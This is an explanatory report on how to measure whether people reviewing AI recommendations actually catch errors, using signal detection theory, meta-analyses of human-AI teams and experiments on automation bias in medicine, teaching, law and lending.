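Two officers can have different catch rates because one is better at recognising errors or because one is more inclined to override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these explanations with signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people distinguish a signal (here, an error in the AI output) from noise. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is the tendency to report an error at a given perceived strength of evidence.

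Sensitivity and response bias can both be calculated from the catch rate (*c*) and the wrong-override rate (*w*). Sensitivity is usually measured by *d′*, which is z(*c*) − z(*w*), where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 3% becomes −1.88. Response bias is measured by the criterion, which is −½[z(*c*) + z(*w*)], and a higher value means more reluctance to intervene. The officers in the running example have a sensitivity of 1.88 and a criterion of 0.94.

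In the next table, their sensitivity stays at 1.88 and only their readiness to intervene changes. The last two columns give the net benefit of review over the AI alone, in units of one wrong override.

| Officers | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net benefit, equal costs | Net benefit, missed error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
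| More reluctant | 30% | 0.8% | 15 | 7.7 | +7.3 | +142.3 |
| As in the example | 50% | 3.0% | 25 | 28.5 | −3.5 | +221.5 |
| More suspicious | 70% | 8.7% | 35 | 83.1 | −48.1 | +266.9 |

The three groups of officers are equally good at recognising a bad recommendation. The lender does best with the reluctant officers, who catch the fewest errors, if both mistakes cost the same, but with the suspicious officers if missed errors cost ten times as much.

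*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold. It multiplies the ratio of right to wrong outputs by how bad a needless override is relative to a missed error, after allowing for any extra value in getting each kind of case right. At the loan desk there are 19 right outputs for each wrong one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, an officer should override only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. A payslip that contradicts the application form might meet that standard, but a vague feeling about the applicant probably would not. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override, the threshold falls to 1.9.

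Overall accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people need before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to judge whether a theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present, so their mistakes shifted towards false positives. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone.

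Benk and Miller measured the threshold for accepting a theme, not for overriding the AI. At a lender, a similar shift could mean more bad approvals and fewer wrong refusals, without changing the total number of mistakes. Participants who knew more about the task were better at the puzzles, but their threshold was no different. The participants were members of the public, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about experienced professionals.

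The distinction also affects what an organisation should do about poor review. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from being unable to tell when to follow it. A lender might reduce the first by changing its instructions or incentives. To reduce the second, loan officers need better evidence or more skill, because telling them to be more vigilant would only lead them to override more recommendations, both right and wrong.

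Studies often report "over-reliance" instead of these rates, and they define it differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), it means accepting incorrect AI advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it covers only cases where a person changes a correct initial decision to match incorrect advice. An officer who was already wrong and accepts incorrect advice is over-reliant only by the first definition. When a person's first judgement matches the AI output, the final decision doesn't show whether they relied on the AI. The catch rate and wrong-override rate avoid this problem because they require only the AI output, the final decision and the right answer.

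### Fairness and consistency

A review step can leave total accuracy unchanged and still move mistakes from one group of people to another. If officers wrongly refuse 28 applicants whom the system would have approved, it matters whether 20 of those applicants are over 60. The lender can check by calculating both rates separately for each group. An officer reviewing one file at a time can't see such a pattern, so Gaube and colleagues suggest monitoring group fairness across many decisions.

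Someone still has to choose a standard for judging the figures. *Automation bias in the AI Act* uses a hiring example from Langer and colleagues, in which a tool selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates. The tool's provider may have set a minimum selection rate that this result breaches, but the legal analysis raises the question of whether that standard would bind the employer's own reviewer. The numbers can also be very small. If there are ten women and ten men, the tool has selected three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would close the gap.

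Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, whoever handles them. A lender can measure it without knowing the right answers, by giving the same files to two officers who don't confer. But officers who accept every recommendation will agree with each other perfectly, so high agreement is a good sign only if the catch rate is also acceptable.

### Speed and reasons

Schoeffer and colleagues define decision quality in terms of right and wrong decisions, which leaves out efficiency. Keeping the two separate is useful because if a lender combined them in one score, a team that halved its review time but made more mistakes could appear to have improved.

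*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports accuracy and time separately. The study compares reviewers with and without an AI assistant as they check court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and most parts of the review took 24% to 34% less time, which is augmentation on both measures. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle rather than 28.9.

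Extra time may have benefits that a short experiment doesn't measure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians form their own judgement could help preserve their diagnostic skills, but their experiment did not test this.

A right decision can rest on a bad reason. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because of their accent when the applicant would in fact have defaulted. An accuracy score would count the refusal as correct, but the applicant could not usefully challenge it, and the officer would probably treat the next applicant the same way. To assess reasons, an auditor can check whether the officer's note cites facts in the file and whether those facts support the decision. A note that only repeats the system's explanation is not evidence of independent review.

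### Decisions with several defensible answers

Some decisions have no single right answer. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about which of two qualified people to interview, and two benefits officers may allow a claimant different amounts of time to repay a debt, without either being wrong. Treating one person's choice as the right answer would mean counting an ordinary difference of opinion as an error.

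An organisation can instead ask a panel of experienced staff to mark each decision as defensible or indefensible, without showing them the AI output or telling them who decided. A catch is then a change from an indefensible output to a defensible decision, and a wrong override is the reverse. A change from one defensible answer to another counts as neither. The result still depends on the panel members' standards, so the organisation should report how often they disagreed.

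An observable outcome doesn't always show which decision was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge bail decisions by what an arrestee would do if released without cash bail. But some people would commit a new crime whatever the judge decided. Under this measure, cash bail is the correct decision for them, even though it wouldn't prevent the crime. The researchers acknowledge this problem and explain that considering the outcomes under both decisions requires stronger assumptions.

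Reviewers also need a way to act on doubts that don't justify an override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts it as a false alarm when someone refuses or cancels an action that breaks no written rule, and recommends raising the matter with whoever is entitled to decide. If loan officers can refer cases to a manager, the lender should record referrals separately and score the manager's final decision. Otherwise, an officer who correctly refers a problem would appear to have missed it.

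## Reading the pooled experiments: people alone, AI alone and the two together

Hundreds of experiments have compared people who use AI with people who work alone, and some have also tested the AI on its own. The same three researchers have published two meta-analyses on this question, each of which combines the results of many experiments into an average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. They kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as at the in-the-loop loan desk.

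*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examines generative AI, which produces text, images or code. For this analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older AI that classifies or predicts | Generative AI |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes, people with AI against people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
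| Average (Hedges' *g*) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes, people with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | 171 |
| Average (Hedges' *g*) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

An effect size measures how large a difference is. One experiment can yield more than one effect size, for example if it tests several kinds of AI help. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each average.

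Both meta-analyses therefore found augmentation but not synergy. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

### What Hedges' *g* measures

Experiments score people in different ways, such as the percentage of images they label correctly or marks out of 40. Hedges' *g* puts these scores on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

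*g* = *J* × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / pooled standard deviation

*J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples.

In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians working alone on clinical cases scored 28.97 on average (standard deviation 4.94), and physicians with AI scored 33.62 (standard deviation 2.50). The pooled standard deviation is 3.92, so the difference of 4.65 points gives a *g* of about 1.18, a large gain, assuming the two sets of scores are independent. But the AI alone scored 33.80. Against that baseline, *g* is about −0.07, a difference that chance could easily explain, so adding physicians did not measurably improve on the AI alone.

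By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time.

A lender can't convert *g* into a number of wrong decisions without knowing how much its officers vary in accuracy. A *g* of −0.23 means about 12 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications if the standard deviation of their accuracy is five percentage points, and about five more if it is two points.

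### Comparing the reviewed decisions with the AI's own

The gain over people alone is very weak evidence about whether human review helps. If the loan officers from the previous section accepted every recommendation without reviewing any of them, they would still make 50 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applications than they would alone. That improvement would count as augmentation in an experiment.

In the supplement to their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues also compare people working with AI against AI alone. The table shows this comparison next to their main results, and separates cases in which AI alone did better than people alone from cases in which people alone did better.

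| People with AI, compared with | All 370 effect sizes | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

(Where two cells describe the same comparison, such as −0.53 and −0.54, they differ slightly because the researchers estimated each row with a separate model.)

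Across all the experiments, the pooled effect of adding a person to the AI was 0.30 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.62), so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or with none. Among 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy, people with AI did better than the AI alone in 165 and worse in 150.

The average combines opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. A lender usually adopts a system because it expects the system to outperform its officers, which would put the lender in the second group.

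In one set of experiments, people and AI together were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. The researchers used the same AI accuracy, screen layout and pool of participants for both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73% and the two together 90%.

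The formula from the previous section shows that participants spoiled 40 more right answers than they corrected wrong ones per 1,000 hotel reviews. Per 1,000 birds, they corrected 170 more than they spoiled. The AI made only 270 mistakes per 1,000 birds, so their catch rate there must have been at least 63%.

Malone suggests, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain the two examples, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, that doesn't prove they reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to identify biased behaviour, and found that only 10 had given participants enough information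 to support the claim. Someone who doesn't know how often an AI is right can't work out how much weight to give its advice.

### Tasks, division of labour, explanations and participants

A moderator is a feature of the experiments, such as the kind of task, that is associated with larger or smaller effects. The strongest moderator in 2024 was whether people or the AI did better alone. It mattered again for augmentation in the 2026 data, where people gained more from AI that did better alone than they did.

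In a decision task, people choose among options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The 2024 average effect for people and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creation. Only 34 effect sizes concerned creation, too few to show that the gain was real. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

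The average was worse still, at −0.53, for tasks with two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. It was −0.59 for AI based on simpler, "shallow" models and close to zero for deep learning. The researchers tested one feature at a time, so these figures may partly reflect the same experiments. The differences between kinds of task may also reflect whether people or AI were better at them. In the 2026 data, AI outperformed people on decisions, but the two performed similarly on creation tasks.

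Most experiments had the person and the AI each make the whole decision. As of 2024, only three experiments, with four effect sizes, had given them separate parts of the task. The average effect was a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

The three arrangements were different. In one, physical therapists corrected the features on which an AI based its assessment of a patient. The resulting assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model labelled the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and left the rest to a person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. But in the third, where people edited summaries drafted by an AI, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below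 the 5.8 that people achieved without the draft.

By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had found that division of labour was associated with greater augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature made no difference. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and a *p*-value of 0.031 or lower would turn up by chance about once in 32 tests. The finding is a reason to try sending only some cases to officers, as Jain and colleagues did with the AI's least confident answers, but it doesn't prove that this will work at a lender.

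In the 2024 studies, explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference. The average gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. In 2026, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002), but *AutoAnalysis* reports no corresponding effect on synergy. Explanations may have led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, which would raise their scores whenever the AI was better than they were. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2024 studies and linked explanations with losses mainly where participants never learned the right answers.

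Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, benefited less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 data (*p* < 0.001), but the 2024 data showed no significant difference. The 2024 results also offer little support for expecting a lender's experienced staff to do better than either group, since the average effect compared with the better of people alone or AI alone was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

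In the 2024 data, the average result for people and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, a possible sign of progress. The −0.35 in the later meta-analysis does not suggest that this improvement continued with generative AI, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

### How much weight the averages can bear

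The larger meta-analysis has less evidence than the 2024 one on the comparison with AI alone, which matters most here. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes (under 9%), from 54 experiments, come with a score for the AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis had 370 because it excluded any paper without such a score. Experiments that test the AI separately may also differ from those that do not.

The results vary widely between experiments. *I*², the share of the variation that does not come from chance differences between samples, was above 90% for every main result in both meta-analyses. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, measured against the better of people alone or AI alone, was about 1.09, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive. The raw count for decisions is similar, with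 140 of the 315 accuracy results (44%) showing synergy.

A confidence interval for an average can make the outcome at a particular workplace seem much more certain than it is. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI raised combined scores for diagnosis and management by 4.88 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12. They also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. It ran from a loss of 31.65 points to a gain of 41.42, and was so wide partly because they had only two studies for this outcome.

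Few of the experiments resemble a loan desk. The 2024 collection includes tasks involving birds, fake reviews and house prices, and its participants range from doctors to students and crowdworkers. *AutoAnalysis* also combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, so a loan officer's faster work could count as a gain, as could fewer mistakes. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) recommends reporting how stable a gain is over time and what it costs, as well as its size, which is all the pooled averages give.

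Publication bias is a smaller worry. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some with disappointing results went unpublished and that 0.64 and 0.53 are somewhat too high. The comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone showed no significant sign of this, and if journals did favour positive results, that would have made the losses look smaller. Leaving out eight unusual experiments still left a loss of −0.20 in the 2026 meta-analysis, down from −0.35.

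The AI agents could have introduced errors. They narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent from a different AI company then rechecked random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted figures. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of the full set.

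The earlier meta-analysis is more reassuring. People carried it out by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies, and it found the same pattern. Research on health care points the same way. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

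### Rare, costly errors

Many organisations keep a human reviewer because they fear a few disastrous mistakes, and a comparison of average performance does not capture the benefit of preventing them. A referee raised this objection to an early draft of the 2024 paper, according to *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's file of comments and replies. The referee argued that people insist on human involvement in bail and radiology because they worry about unusual cases, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

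The researchers agreed, and added that people may be worth including, even where AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. They proposed scores that weight each error by how much harm it does, and also recommended the comparison with people alone for high-stakes settings. The weighted scores answer the referee's point, but the comparison with people alone doesn't, because it is another average and can't show which of the AI's errors would get through without a reviewer.

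Suppose one of the AI's 50 errors at the loan desk is a recommendation to approve a forged application for a very large loan. That mistake would cost the lender 1,000 units, and every other mistake costs one unit. The officers catch the forgery and correct 20 of the other 49 errors, but they wrongly overrule 38 correct recommendations. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to 67, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.3%, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis of accuracy. But the total cost of the mistakes falls from 1,049 units to 67.

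Experiments of the usual size would probably miss this benefit. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study in the 2024 collection consisted of one session, with a median of 30 cases. If a disastrous error occurs once in 1,000 cases, only about 3% of participants would see one in their 30 cases. Small changes in ordinary accuracy are also hard to detect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a gain of 0.4 percentage points, based on ratings from more than 420 people, but estimates that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

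The pooled experiments don't show that reviewers catch rare errors, either. The AI in the hotel and bird tests was wrong in 27% of cases, so participants were often reminded that it could fail. A loan officer who sees one forgery a year gets far fewer reminders, and Bainbridge's evidence on how quickly attention fades gives some reason to doubt that the officer would catch it. Neither meta-analysis measured how many forged applications loan officers stop, so a lender that keeps its officers for this purpose has to find out.

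## Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

A lender might wait years for enough forged applications to learn whether its officers notice them. Researchers can measure the catch rate directly and sooner by knowingly giving reviewers wrong AI outputs and counting how many they correct. But in these experiments errors are usually more common than at work, and reviewers' mistakes harm nobody.

### A heart-sound system that gradually fails

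The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, which appeared in November 2026, imitates a system that works well at first and then breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. For each of 40 recordings, they listened through headphones, saw two visual displays of the sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests.

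The AI's recommendations got worse over four blocks of ten recordings, until all of them were wrong in the last block. The researchers introduced these errors by hand, after using a pilot study to make the blocks similarly difficult. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they classified a recording. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think before they see the recommendation. The first answers also provide a baseline for how well people did without the AI.

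Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so a right answer meant catching an error, and 58% is also the catch rate. Tossing a coin would have produced about 50%. Harder recordings do not explain the fall, since the unaided first answers showed no significant decline across the four blocks.

Participants also rejected good advice. They scored only 81% in the first block, when the AI was still right nine times out of ten, so they must have overturned between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its errors.

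Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the people who had judged first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. Individual scores varied so much that a rough 95% confidence interval for this 13-point difference runs from −2 to 27 points. The result doesn't support cognitive forcing in this task, but it doesn't establish that judging first did harm. A later section compares this result with other tests of the method.

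Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline, but most did not, even though they had just seen ten wrong recommendations in a row.

Participants also rated their confidence in their own answers and their trust in the system. Those who judged first were less confident in their unaided answers by the third block, even though those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the system did not fall comparably until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have made physicians doubt themselves instead of the AI. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no group heard a lower figure.

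The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline, though, because unaided accuracy stayed steady. The last block combined complete failure with mismatched displays, so the researchers can't separate the two effects. A real malfunction would probably be subtler, perhaps affecting only one kind of patient, but a doctor at work could examine the patient and look at other test results. Experience made no measurable difference, but nearly half of the participants had no professional experience.

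### Mammograms, experience and training

An earlier experiment found lower catch rates among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

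The table shows the results for those 40 mammograms. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. The last column is accuracy, calculated with the formula. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time.

| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong (catch rate) | Right overall |
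|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Review therefore made the suggestions less accurate in two of the three groups. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, improved accuracy by about one percentage point, but there were only five of them.

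The figures compare mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have classified correctly without a suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening.

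Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

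Knowing about AI is different from having experience of the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

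*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, reports a trial in which the group given faulty advice scored 76%, compared with 90% for the group given error-free advice. Every participant had taken an AI training course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial shows only that the training did not prevent automation bias. It can't establish Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference. An organisation therefore can't treat a training certificate as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

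### The same mistake with an AI or a human label

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation from a machine may be deferring to it, or might have accepted the same recommendation just as readily from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a wrong mark and varying who had supposedly given it.

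Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed whether each of the student's five answers was correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. The teacher then chose a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one, so keeping the 5 counted as an error of three points.

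With the harsh mark, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. The difference was 0.20 points, or about 14% of the average error when they thought the mark came from a colleague. It rose to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. With the lenient mark, the average errors were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI. That difference was not significant, but the confidence interval included moderate effects in either direction.

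For someone judging a review step, the remaining error is more worrying than the effect of the label. The checklist nearly gave teachers the answer, yet on average they left between 46% and 64% of the original three-point error uncorrected, depending on the version and the label. Some may have been applying other standards, since several commented that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. They also had little incentive to be careful, since the reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

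The researchers attribute much of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to how able and responsible teachers thought the grader was. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Teachers answered the questions about the grader after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human in both versions, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

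In another experiment, which Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. These experiments suggest that people often follow wrong advice whatever its source, and that they defer somewhat more to AI in particular circumstances. If so, a lender can't solve the problem simply by having a manager approve the officers' decisions, because the manager would see the officers' answers first.

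### Court files with the evidence attached

Reviewers did much better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Its 66 participants were law students who checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within the time limit. Case files averaged about 55 pages. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without an AI assistant.

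The assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each part of a requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Before writing its answer, the software checked that each quotation or table appeared in the file. A student could then open the page and see the passage highlighted.

The students who had this help were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but only in a few cases per requirement.

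The 5.3 points measure how much the AI helped the students. If we average the published results across the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone about 93%, and the two together about 94%. The students' review therefore added about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, and the study did not establish that this gain was more than chance.

A rough estimate from these averages is that if the students caught half of the AI's mistakes, they also overturned nearly 3% of its right answers. Those rates are almost the same as at the imaginary loan desk, where review made decisions slightly worse because the AI was already right 95% of the time.

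Much of the assisted students' gain over unaided students came from raising fewer needless objections. When checking for technical defects that a creditor could amend, assisted students accepted 82% of valid cases, compared with 69% for unaided students. Unaided students caught 8 of 11 of the most serious defects, which should have prevented a judgment altogether, and assisted students caught 9 of 11. The assistant made a larger difference when a creditor had asked for the wrong amount. Assisted students caught 17 of 18 of these defects, while unaided students caught 11. But these counts are too small to show how reliably students would catch the rarest and most harmful errors.

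Court staff spend about four minutes on a case, less than half the time the students had, and don't have the same explicit checklist, but they have far more experience. The study lasted only four hours, so it can't show whether staff would check the quotations as carefully after several months. The researchers plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that helped design the assistant.

### What makes an error detectable

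The table compares the four main experiments.

| | Heart sounds | School marks | Mammograms | Court files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers could check | A sound and its visual displays | A checklist of right and wrong answers | The image | Quotations with links to the page |
| Wrong AI outputs | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | The one mark each teacher saw | 30%, after ten right suggestions | About 2% to 13%, depending on the requirement |
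| What reviewers learned about accuracy | The researchers gave a figure of 96% | The label gave only the source | The first ten suggestions were right | The study mentions no figure |
| Result | 58% of errors caught in the last block | About half of the error remained | 20% to 46% of errors caught | Most errors caught |

The experiments differ in too many ways for this table to show a cause, but ease of checking probably helps explain the court result. A student can compare a date with the quoted sentence in seconds, while a faint heart murmur takes training to hear, and listening again may not resolve the doubt.

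*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists in China found 50 of 51 prescriptions for an inappropriate condition when they had AI help, and 31 without it. They could check these prescriptions against the diagnosis or the package insert. This is indirect evidence about whether reviewers catch AI errors, because the study counted mistakes in prescriptions, not mistakes by the AI.

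Making a decision easy to check is not enough if reviewers don't act on what they find. The teachers could see that four answers out of five were correct, but many still gave too low a mark. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was probably high, but they were reluctant to move far from the mark they were shown. If a lender's reviewers showed the same pattern, adding more information to the file would not fix it.

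An AI's explanation may also persuade a reviewer without giving them any evidence to check, as when a loan officer reads a fluent account of why an applicant is a bad risk. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

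Some outputs take almost as much work to check as to produce. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access may have helped so little because judging a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so physicians could not readily tell when to accept the model's answer. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, since the trial did not test it.

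Ashoo divides the checking of an AI answer into three steps, each harder than the last: whether the sources contain what the AI attributes to them, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows for this patient. Linked quotations help mostly with the first step. Suppose the lender's system recommends approval and quotes the monthly income from a payslip. The officer can confirm the figure immediately, but the quotation will match the payslip even if the payslip is forged. To catch the fraud, the officer needs a source that the applicant did not supply, such as the employer's records.

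The AI's mistakes may also fall on the cases that people find hardest. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, used a system that compares the pills in a bottle with the prescription. In 93% of its misidentifications, the system confused two pills of the same colour and shape. A pharmacist who looks only at colour and shape would miss these errors. The study measured trust, not how often pharmacists caught errors, but it shows a risk in testing reviewers with made-up errors. If a lender tests its reviewers by changing recommendations at random, many of those errors may be easier to spot than the ones its model makes.

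Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of targets, but raised fewer false alarms, as targets became rarer. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of cases. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in this case, because a majority vote repeats a mistake that most people make.

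This suggests that an experiment with 30% wrong outputs may overstate the share of errors officers catch when only 5% of outputs are wrong. It may also overstate how often they override correct outputs. But error frequency can't be the whole explanation. The court students saw few errors and caught most of them, while the heart-sound participants did little better than chance when the AI was always wrong.

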